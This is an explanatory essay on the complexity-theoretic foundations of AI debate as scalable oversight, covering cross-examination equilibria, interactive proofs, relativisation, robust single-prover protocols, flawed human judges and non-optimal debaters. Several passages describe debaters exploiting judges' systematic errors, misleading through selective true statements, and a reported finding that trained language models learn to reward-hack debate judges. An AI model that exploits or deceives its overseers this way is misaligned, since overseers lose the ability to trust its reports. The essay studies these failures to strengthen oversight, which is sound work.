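A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with one another, so that Bob can't show a contradiction, but she also wants Bob to be unable to predict what they agree on. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium because these aims conflict. They illustrate the conflict with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, in which all four players are copies of each other. Team-mates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team knowing.

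A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each player picks each move with some probability, independently of their team-mate, and the opposing team knows these probabilities.

| How both members of a team play | A best reply | Average gain for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Both play paper | 1 |
| Rock or scissors, with equal chances | Both play rock | 3/4 |
| All three moves with equal chances | Both play any one move | 2/3 |

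In the last row, the randomising team's members choose different moves in two games out of three, and lose those games. When they choose the same move, they win, lose and draw equally often.

The team still loses on average if its members use other probabilities. Its opponents can always play the move that beats the team's most likely move. Let b be the probability that a member of the team plays the same move as the opponents, and c the probability that a member plays the move that beats theirs. The opponents then gain 1 − b² − 2c² on average. Neither b nor c exceeds the probability of the most likely move, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so b² + 2c² is at most 1/2. The opponents therefore gain at least half a point per game on average.

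Each team can average at least half a point by switching to its best reply. In an equilibrium neither team gains by switching, so both must already average at least that much. But one team's gain is the other's loss, so their averages add up to zero, and the game therefore has no equilibrium.

This is consistent with Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if each player can draw a complete plan at random before the game starts. If a team counted as one player, it could draw "both rock", "both paper" or "both scissors" with equal chances, which would give an equilibrium worth 0 to each team. But the team-mates would need to see the result of the same secret draw, and the rules forbid that.

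A player who remembers everything can do just as well by randomizing separately at each decision as by choosing a complete plan at random at the start. Separate randomization can be worse for a player who forgets, because later decisions can't take account of earlier random choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, 2024) studies different equilibrium concepts for such games and how hard the equilibria are to compute. Even deciding whether a zero-sum game of this kind has an equilibrium in which players randomize separately at each decision is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

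### What optimal play could mean without an equilibrium

The same thing can happen in the tiling debate. Suppose the floor is a row of four squares, the first must be red and the last blue, and neighbouring squares must have the same colour. No plan works, so Bob should win. Alice has to change colour within at least one of the three neighbouring pairs. Under the rules above, Bob names a pair of squares before any copy answers.

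If Bob knows Alice's probabilities, he wins at least 255 debates in 256, by the earlier calculation. If Alice knows Bob's, she can change colour at the place he is least likely to name. He names it at most one time in three, so she wins at least two debates in three. No equilibrium exists, because each would have to win at least this often and their chances of winning add up to 1.

One way to restore the equilibrium is to let Alice's copies share a secret die. She then changes colour at one of the three places at random, and Bob has to guess which, so she wins two debates in three even though the correct answer is no. With a million squares she would win nearly all of them. When the squares form a row, Bob could do better by questioning copies first, with each answer halving the stretch that contains the change of colour. This may not work on a floor, because an answer about one square needn't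 tell him in which direction the clash lies.

Feigenbaum and colleagues allowed their forgetful player this kind of shared randomness, since each player draws a complete strategy at random at the start and keeps to it. Their games still decide every problem in NEXP, with the correct side winning at least two times in three. This result needs a more elaborate referee than the judge in the tiling debate. The theorem MIP = NEXP relies on such a referee, and on an encoding that spreads any error over so much of the proof that random checks are likely to find it.

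Another option is to treat every copy as a separate player. Nash's theorem then applies even without shared coins. In the rock-paper-scissors game, if all four players choose each move with equal probability, none of them gains by changing strategy alone. But if both members of one team switched to rock, they would gain two-thirds of a point on average. Copies of one AI system share parameters, so a training update changes them all at once and could easily produce that joint switch.

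The proof for NEXP works if optimal play means that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then plays the best reply to it. When the answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that beats every strategy Bob has. When the answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to each of her strategies, but he may need a different reply for each. In the row of four squares, for example, no single strategy of Bob's beats all three of Alice's false plans. This problem doesn't arise in plain debate, because Bob can base his reply on what he has seen Alice say.

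If the debaters learn by self-play, neither settles on a strategy first. Bob may learn to look where Alice's plans usually fail. Alice then does better by moving the flaw, and Bob has to start looking again. Barnes and colleagues warn that this could make training on the game unstable.

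## If a single prover already reaches PSPACE, why add an opponent?

Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted party. This result is IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". Shamir completed the proof, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Debate still adds a second debater because the one-prover proof needs the judge's final check written out as a formula, and nobody can write out human judgement that way.

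### How one prover convinces a judge

In an interactive proof, Alice is a prover with unlimited computing power who wants the judge to accept a claim. The judge, whom this literature calls the verifier, runs in polynomial time, tosses coins, and questions her over many rounds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, state the two standard requirements:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that makes the judge accept with certainty.
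- Soundness: if the claim is false, the judge accepts with at most some small probability, whatever strategy Alice uses and however long she computes.

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns a quantified formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). "For all x" multiplies the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there exists x" combines the same two values by the rule for "or". The resulting expression agrees with the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has values at numbers that don't represent true or false, such as x = 37.

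The claim "for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true" is false, because x might be false. In a debate, Bob would set x to false and Alice would have no reply. Without Bob, the judge can proceed as follows, doing all arithmetic modulo 101 so that the only numbers are 0 to 100.

1. The judge asks Alice for the polynomial g(x) that gives the value of "there is a y such that x and y are both true". The correct one is g(x) = x. But Alice's claim requires g(0) × g(1) = 1, so she has to send something else, such as g(x) = 1.
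2. The judge picks a random value for x, say 37. Alice's polynomial gives 1 there, and the correct value is 37.
3. The judge asks for the polynomial h(y) that gives the value of "x and y" when x is 37. The correct one is h(y) = 37y, but "there exists" would turn that into 37, and Alice needs 1. She sends h(y) = y instead.
4. The judge picks a random value for y, say 5. Alice's polynomial gives 5. The judge works out 37 × 5, which is 84 modulo 101, and rejects the claim.

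Alice can't do much better with other polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The judge allows degree 2 for g and degree 1 for h, so at most two of the 101 values in step 2 would let her escape, and at most one in step 4. Her chance of escaping is therefore below 3%. With a larger prime, near 10³⁰, her chance would be only about 10⁻²⁴, even over 10,000 rounds with 100 lucky values in each.

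Longer formulas need extra rounds, because each quantifier can double the degree. In those rounds the judge has Alice replace x² with x, which changes nothing when x is 0 or 1.

### What makes a false claim fail

The judge in this example used random values to catch the false claim without learning that "x is false" is the counterexample, and nobody had to find it. Soundness in an interactive proof therefore requires no assumption about how anyone plays, whereas in a debate a false claim fails only if Bob finds the refutation.

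The single-prover theorem does assume optimal play when the claim is true. Alice must then supply the correct polynomials, which for a long formula can mean combining exponentially many cases. If she can't, the judge rejects a true claim. The judge can avoid being misled by asking for a proof of each answer, since "no" answers to PSPACE problems also have interactive proofs. If neither proof succeeds, the judge knows that the question is still open. A debate, by contrast, names a winner even when the debaters are too weak to settle the question.

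On soundness alone, then, one prover is clearly better than two debaters.

### When judgement is a black box

In step 4 the judge could evaluate the formula at x = 37 and y = 5 because the judge had the formula. Suppose that in the last step the judge instead asks a person whether a contract would be acceptable with clause x and amendment y. The person can assess the contract with or without the clause, but has no opinion about a contract in which the clause is present to degree 37. With two variables, the judge could ask about all four combinations and work out the polynomial from the answers, but with 100 variables this would take 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

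Complexity theorists model such a person as an oracle, a black box that any party may query. A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises because H can query the oracle in its final check, and the quantifiers in front of that check do not change.

No single-prover protocol can avoid the problem for every oracle. Suppose Alice claims that none of 10³⁰ possible messages would offend a certain person, and some protocol lets the judge accept such a claim, when it is true, after asking the person about at most a million messages. Now suppose a second person differs only in being offended by one message. Alice can say exactly what she would have said about the first person, and the judge notices a difference only by asking about that one message. For at least one choice of message, the chance of this is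 at most 10⁻²⁴, so the judge almost certainly accepts a false claim. In a debate, Bob names the offensive message and the judge asks about it.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the failure also occurs with random oracles, not just specially built ones. If a coin toss settles each of an oracle's answers, then with probability 1 some PSPACE problems have no interactive proof relative to it. This refuted a conjecture attributed to Bennett and Gill, that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. IP ≠ PSPACE holds for almost all oracles but is false without one.

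Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as holding that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is weaker than a theorem. Human judgements have a good deal of pattern, unlike the coin tosses that make up a random oracle, so a protocol that used the pattern could work for people even if it failed for random oracles. A developer could also replace the person with a neural network trained to imitate them. The network's parameters are known, so a single-prover proof applies to it in principle, but Alice would then be proving how the network would judge, which may differ from how the person would. Relativising also doesn't make a protocol practical, since the debate theorem relativises and still needs unbounded debaters.

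### Two provers who may collude

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that multi-prover interactive proofs decide exactly the problems in NEXP. This result, MIP = NEXP, is the counterpart to IP = PSPACE. In these proofs, the judge questions two provers who may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. A false claim fails with high probability whatever plan they agree on, even if both are trying to deceive the judge.

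Without an opponent, the judge in the tiling problem has to find any clash itself. If a floor 10³⁰ squares wide has a single clash, and the judge asks the provers about a random pair of neighbouring squares, the chance of hitting the clash is less than one in 10⁶⁰. The provers therefore have to encode the plan as a polynomial, which spreads the error, and answer from that encoding. Most of the points where the judge might check the polynomial don't correspond to any square, so the method fails with an oracle for the same reason as before. Chang and colleagues extended their result to multi-prover systems.

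Cross-examination works without the encoding because Bob points out the inconsistency. This requires that Bob can find the inconsistency and gains nothing by helping Alice.

| Problems | Whom the judge questions | What makes a false claim fail | Relativises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | The judge's random checks | No |
| PSPACE | Two debaters | Bob's refutation | Yes |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | The judge's random checks | No |
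| NEXP | Two debaters with cross-examination | Bob's choice of questions to Alice's copies | Yes |

Some earlier multi-prover systems also had competing provers, including one that Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz described in 1988. In *Alternation in Interaction*, Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter who talks privately to a Republican and a Democrat. The Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book and so knows the Democrat's strategy. They proved that one private exchange with each is enough for every problem in NEXP.

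With Alice as the Democrat and Bob as the Republican, their method starts from a system in which two provers cooperate.

1. The judge draws the two questions that the cooperating provers would have received.
2. The judge tosses a coin and sends Alice one of the two. She answers as the corresponding prover would.
3. The judge sends Bob both questions, and he reports how Alice would answer each.
4. If Bob misreports the answer that Alice actually gave, she wins. Otherwise the judge applies the original test to the two answers Bob reported.

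If the claim is true, Alice's answers would pass the test, so Bob has to misreport at least one of them. He doesn't know which question she received, so the judge catches him at least half the time. If the claim is false, he reports both answers truthfully and they almost certainly fail the test. Sending m pairs of questions at once reduces Bob's chance of misreporting undetected to 2⁻ᵐ.

This depends on Bob knowing Alice's exact answers. Kiwi and colleagues also studied a smaller version, in which the judge tosses only about log n coins and each answer has a fixed length. Provers with fixed strategies can decide every problem in NP in this version. If the provers may randomise, Bob knows only the odds of each answer, as in the rock-paper-scissors game, and a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the outcome by linear programming. The class therefore drops to P, which the judge could have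 decided alone.

Adding an opponent doesn't make this proof relativise. The proof reuses the polynomial encoding of the cooperating system it starts from. The judge also draws all the questions, so Bob cannot point out a flaw, whereas in debate and cross-examination he chooses what the judge checks.

### Doing without the opponent

In its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in at least some way. It asks whether multi-prover techniques could improve them, and lists games between a single prover and a verifier as a separate line of work.

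In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues studied the single prover. They consider the assumptions behind debate unrealistic: that both AI systems have the right incentives, that they have equal computational abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last assumption because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This criticism does not quite fit the theorem, which assumes optimal play rather than an honest disposition, though optimal play may be just as unrealistic for a trained system.

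Their own theorems are about much easier problems than PSPACE. As in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice runs a polynomial-time computation that queries an oracle many times, and the judge must verify the result with far fewer queries. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which a person's opinion decides whether each passage is correct. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can do this for every computation. For instance, if the question is whether the number of correct passages is even, one wrong opinion reverses the answer, so the judge would have to check every passage.

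Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that falsifying at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one falsified answer may change many of those questions. Only the falsified answers count toward ε, and the oracle can still answer the changed questions correctly.

Their most economical protocol for robust computations works like this.

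1. Alice lists every question that the computation puts to the oracle, with the answers. She sends the judge a hash of the list, a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents her from changing it later.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with the listed answers, outputs yes.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

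For a contract with 10,000 passages and ε = 1%, the judge consults the person about 200 passages. If more than 1% of Alice's listed answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss the errors is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,400 checks, it falls below one in a million. If no more than 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right.

The protocol is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time, since an unbounded Alice could find two lists with the same fingerprint. The debate theorem, by contrast, assumes unbounded debaters. Chen and colleagues also prove versions that are sound against unbounded provers. These need roughly 1/ε oracle queries if no query depends on an earlier answer, and roughly d/ε if the queries come in d successive levels. But part of the judge's running time grows in proportion to ε times the total number of queries in the computation.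 So for a fixed ε, the judge asks the person fewer questions but saves much less computing time.

It is unclear how many important tasks are robust. Checking whether every passage in the contract is correct isn't, because a single bad passage changes the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view. This helps with accidental errors, which tend to be scattered, but a dishonest prover can concentrate false answers on one passage. If five people review each of 10,000 passages, Alice has to falsify only three of 50,000 opinions to hide one bad passage. That is 0.006% of the answers, compared with 0.01% when one person reviews each passage, so this kind of redundancy makes the computation slightly less robust. A cleverer use of redundancy may do better, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem. In a debate, if Bob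 noticed the bad passage, he would point to it and the judge would ask about it.

The second restriction is that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, which the judge may query at any number, including ones that encode no real question. Alice then commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, and proves that the computation accepts with them. The judge picks a random number u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). If Alice has falsified even one answer, F differs from the correct polynomial and the two agree at very few points, so a single query almost certainly exposes her. With this restriction, the computation needn't be robust. This is the argument behind IP = PSPACE, and *Affine Relativization* shows more generally that the proofs of PSPACE ⊆ IP and NEXP ⊆ MIP survive when an oracle has this kind of algebraic structure.

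Chen and colleagues point out that a standard construction extends any database, such as a copy of the web, to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a typical point depends on every entry, so someone the judge trusts has to process the whole database to answer one query. No one knows how to construct such an extension for a human judge, and the judge can't supply its values.

In both kinds of protocol, the judge also needs a description of the computation, because Alice proves only that a known procedure gives a certain output. The PSPACE theorem for debate has the same limitation, since H checks the last step against M's rules. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when nobody knows a procedure for doing it.

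## What do the theorems say about finding the truth?

By the PSPACE theorem, every problem in the class has a judge that makes the value of the game equal to the correct answer. But someone trying to find the truth usually sees only one debate, can't design a judge for the question, and may be asking something that no algorithm can answer.

### What one win shows

As the eight-debate game showed, an error-free judge can still announce the wrong answer when a debater makes a mistake. In the prime debate, Alice can win with the wrong answer, seven, if Bob disputes even one correct count. If the judge knew that Bob had played optimally, Alice's win would prove her answer right, however she played, because Bob would have beaten a wrong answer. But the judge would have to count primes to check how Bob played, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

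Irving and colleagues make the more modest claim that, in a single debate, the line of argument strong opponents choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the loser misses a refutation, which the theorem assumes never happens. Suppose Alice always wins when she is right. If Bob misses the refutation in one out of ten cases where she is wrong, her win multiplies the odds that she is right by ten. If he misses it in nine out of ten, her win multiplies them by only about 1.1.

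### A judge who makes one mistake

The theorem lets the designer pick the judge H to suit the problem ("we can choose a polynomial time judge"), and in the prime debate H never misclassifies a number. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error".

Now suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime but is right about every other number. Alice truthfully claims that there are six primes up to 16, and Bob plays to win.

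| Range in dispute | Alice's count (true) | Numbers the judge would call prime | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Alice ends up claiming that 9 is not prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins. She couldn't have saved her answer of six by adjusting the counts, because this judge would call seven numbers prime. If her counts add up to six, at least one is lower than the judge's, and Bob disputes that one. If she had opened with seven, she could have matched the judge's count every time. Optimal play therefore gives the answer seven, which is how many numbers up to 16 this judge would call prime, rather than how many are prime.

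The judge is right about 15 numbers out of 16. If the range had a million numbers and the judge made the same single mistake, the judge would be right 99.9999% of the time, but the truthful debater would still lose every debate about the exact total. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because an optimal debater with a false answer steers the debate towards whatever the judge gets wrong.

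A longer debate could help. If the rules let Alice add that 9 is 3 × 3, and the judge accepted the multiplication, she would win. The mistake does harm only if no argument the rules allow would correct it.

Irving and colleagues tried debate with a flawed judge in 2018, using a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. An honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels. To approximate optimal play, both searched ahead with full access to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels, whereas the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images. The errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, while the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For example, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point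 to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), current language models trained to debate also learn to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. Limits of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect in research by AI agents, where most of the remaining mistakes would be ones that human reviewers are unlikely to catch.

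### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving later proposed a rule for judges who make systematic mistakes. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on up to that fraction. If both debaters are unbounded, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this many errors.

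With ε = 1/16, Bob may change the judge's verdict on one number in the prime debate. Alice can no longer win by claiming that there are seven primes, because Bob can overrule the judge about 9. She can't win with six either, because Bob can leave the judge's mistake uncorrected. But she can win by claiming that there are between six and eight primes, which is true, though less precise than the false answer that won before.

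The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters would steer towards, which might be so strange that most fall within the small fraction of normal questions that people get wrong. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could provide a partial check, or that developers could raise ε until it started to obstruct useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second method sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

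*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also allows for human error in a setting where a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever applies the method must supply bounds on both rates.

### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges might believe whatever they want to hear. Because of belief bias, people tend to rate an argument by whether it fits their beliefs instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind. His refutation might also depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

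*AI safety via debate* argues that the PSPACE argument suggests a threshold of judge quality, above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do in practice. The paper leaves open whether people are above it. If they aren't, it suggests taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. Better instructions might also help, since people can score higher on science tests when the instructions emphasise knowledge over belief. UK AISI lists a related open problem of whether weighting judges' responses by their confidence would help.

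The theorem gives less support for a threshold than this suggests, because it covers only judges who make no errors. The judge who was right about 99.9999% of numbers still failed, so any threshold would have to depend on which mistakes survive the best counter-argument, as well as how many there are. A majority vote helps if judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. But if all three believe that 9 is prime, voting doesn't correct the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

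Optimal debaters would also try to influence the bias itself. Irving and colleagues point out that this helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurts otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges, about half of whom started with a correct belief and the rest with a false one. The result in its title is encouraging for human judges, but less so for the 2018 paper's plan to save human time by training models to predict people's verdicts and having those models judge most debates.

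### Winning statements need not be true

With an error-free judge, optimal play guarantees a correct verdict but doesn't make every statement honest. Suppose Alice has to show that 91 is not prime. She says that 91 is 7 × 13, and adds that 89 is not prime either. The judge checks only the multiplication, so she wins. Her play was optimal, but 89 is prime, so a reader of the debate may come away with a false belief.

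If Bob exposed the remark about 89, a human judge could punish it, and Irving and colleagues recommend instructing judges to do so even when the verdict then fails to answer the original question. But a debater can also mislead with true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can influence what the judge learns beyond the question at hand by choosing which correct claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

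A debater in a lost position has even more freedom. If Bob can refute whatever Alice says, a confession and an elaborate lie both lose, so both are optimal. If Bob might make a mistake, the lie is the better choice. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. They suggest that judges could award scores between −1 and 1 instead of wins and losses, so that such gambles would lower a debater's expected reward, but this would require more information from the judge.

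In the theorem, one debater always has to defend a wrong answer, but in the training game that Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters choose their own answers. If Alice can choose any count in the prime debate and the judge makes no mistakes, she can win only by answering six and giving the true count for each half. Optimal play makes her honest here because the verdict depends on everything she says.

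### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on what they call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it is true, they hope that three other things are true as well:

- In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
- Self-play or a similar training method can find approximate equilibria, and training is stable near them.
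- Debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

*AI Safety via Debate* treats it as an empirical question whether its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, holds in a particular setting. The PSPACE theorem doesn't depend on this claim, and doesn't prove it for real debaters, whose computation is limited. The theorem assumes debaters with unbounded computation, who can find any refutation that exists, so it only requires that a refutation exist.

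In the prime debate, Alice can lie just by naming two counts that add up to seven, but Bob has to count primes to refute her, which takes an enormous amount of work when the range is large. The theorem still holds even though lying is much easier here than refuting the lie. One could instead take "harder" to mean that a lie loses when both sides play perfectly. The theorem implies this for a suitable judge, but that result doesn't cover debaters who make mistakes.

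The claim could also be true where no theorem applies. Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge couldn't see the photograph, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In one example, the honest debater points to the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. The liar has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play. But they ran no formal experiment, and they accepted that someone could believe this about cats and dogs while doubting it for complex moral questions.

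### Questions without a fixed answer or familiar terms

The theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer. A question like where to go on holiday has none unless someone first decides what makes one destination better than another. The game still has a value, but that value only shows which answer the judge would favour after hearing the best arguments from both sides.

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to admit ignorance in such cases, if they can defend it. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If judges accept claims of ignorance too easily, the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can know anything, which would make debate useless. Developers would notice this, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which Bob can't win by pointing out that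 Alice should have admitted ignorance.

Other questions involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The debate narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either may still be able to check that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Alice can't keep moving her objection to another step, because she has said where the first mistake is.

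They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. The example also relies on the argument being in a form the judge can check mechanically. People often reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and the theorem doesn't cover debates about such reasoning.

### Evidence that has to be weighed

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied how perfect debaters can lead a judge to a wrong answer. In their simplest model, the world is a list of facts, and each debater reveals a fixed number of them and cannot lie about any. The judge updates by Bayes' rule but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal.

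Suppose the question is whether ten statements are all true, and each has a 50% chance of being true. All ten are in fact true, but each debater can reveal only five facts. The honest debater reveals five, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then puts the chance that the other five are all true at 1 in 32, so optimal debaters both give an answer of about 3%, although the correct answer is 100%. A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, which the honest debater then has to reveal.

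Debates like those in the PSPACE proof handle the ten statements easily. Alice claims that all ten are true, Bob has to name a false one, and the judge checks it. Kovařík and Carey consider such general claims critical to the success of debate, but their simple model doesn't allow them.

General claims help less when each fact only shifts the odds. Suppose ten independent facts each double the odds in favour of yes, and one fact divides them by eight. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together gives 128 to 1 in favour. If each debater can present only three facts, one side raises the odds to 8 to 1 and the other cancels this with its single strong fact. The judge ends at even odds, although both sides played optimally.

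Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure whether it works in general. A summary can also depend too heavily on the judge being right about every item. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers do, one misjudged paper reverses the conclusion. If she says 66, the conclusion survives 16 such mistakes. Under their rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to such errors.

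However, the errors may not be independent. If 40 of the 66 papers use the same faulty data, the same fault undermines all 40. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies correlated evidence as a problem that existing debate protocols have no good way to solve.

### When a liar picks the noise

The halving debate has trouble with random processes because Alice can choose the noise herself. Suppose a simulated share price rises or falls by one point at each of 100 steps, with equal chances. Alice can claim that it rises by 100 points and defend this with a history in which every step is plausible, even though the whole history has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰.

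Here Bob could point out that random fluctuations should roughly cancel. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a telltale sign always exists. Bob could also present a second plausible history with a different result, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical history. They left finding a natural protocol as an open problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* answered it in 2023 with a protocol in which the debaters draw the random numbers jointly. Holland and colleagues set out the steps:

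1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability.
4. If Bob thinks that Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge estimates it by sampling that step many times.

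If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is also uniformly random, so Alice can no longer choose a run of lucky rises. The guarantee also requires that small errors in the stated probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

In the trial debates that led to cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge who catches one debater lying can then rule for the other, and can accept as true any claim both debaters agree on. This is much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

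Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption might be false, but argued that this wouldn't affect optimal play. Suppose that, under this instruction, an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. If the rules treat both players alike, an optimal strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. A dishonest strategy can't do that, because it loses to the honest debater more than half the time. Optimal debaters are therefore honest, however the judge would decide between two liars.

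During training, two dishonest debaters may often face each other. If both say that 9 is prime, a judge who follows the instruction accepts the claim without checking. Two copies of the same system could also make this mistake sincerely, since they are likely to share errors. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a judge who reliably favors a debater only when it is completely honest might not reward one for lying a little less, which would make it harder for training to reach honest play.

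## What happens when the debaters are not optimal?

In the prime debate, Alice claimed that there are seven primes up to 16 when there are six, and Bob beat her by disputing a false count four times in a row. Now suppose that Bob can't count primes and picks each half by tossing a coin. If Alice gives true counts everywhere except on the path that leads to 9, only one of the 16 possible final claims is false, and Bob reaches it one time in 16. With 2ⁿ numbers, his chance is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100. Alice then wins almost every debate with a false claim, although the value of the game hasn't changed.

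### Small mistakes over many rounds

Suppose a better Bob picks the wrong half in only 1% of rounds, and that his mistakes are independent. The probability that he gets through 100 rounds without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If he errs in 5% of rounds, it falls to about 0.6%. To win nine debates out of ten, he could make at most about one mistake per thousand rounds.

These figures depend heavily on Bob's errors being independent from round to round. If he errs in every round on 1% of questions and never on the rest, his average error rate is still 1%, but he wins 99% of debates. If his errors are spread so evenly that every debate contains exactly one, he wins none. Assuming a constant error rate also overstates Bob's chances, because Alice decides where to put the false count and can choose the places where he errs most.

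An honest Alice can also make mistakes. Suppose she correctly claims that there are six primes up to 16, but gives 5 and 1 for the two halves instead of 4 and 2. The two counts still add up to six, but both are false, so Bob can pursue a false claim in either half.

Repeating the debate helps if Bob has a reasonable chance of winning each time. If Alice never makes a mistake when she is right, one win for Bob is enough to show that she is wrong. If Bob wins 37% of the time, he loses ten independent debates in a row only about 1% of the time. If he wins 0.6% of the time, he needs nearly 800 debates to be equally reliable. If he guesses in each of 100 rounds, he needs more than 10³⁰ debates.

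### Nearly optimal play

The usual way to relax optimal play is to ask for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could raise its probability of winning by more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If the debaters play such an equilibrium on a question and the judge makes no errors, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ε. If the correct answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that wins against anything Bob does, so switching to it would raise her probability of winning to 1. She can gain at most ε by switching, so she must already win with probability at least 1 − ε. If the correct answer is no, the same argument applies to Bob.

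Good individual moves don't guarantee a small ε. If Bob has an independent 1% chance of making a losing error in each of 100 rounds, he wins only 37% of the debates he could always win with optimal play, so ε is 0.63.

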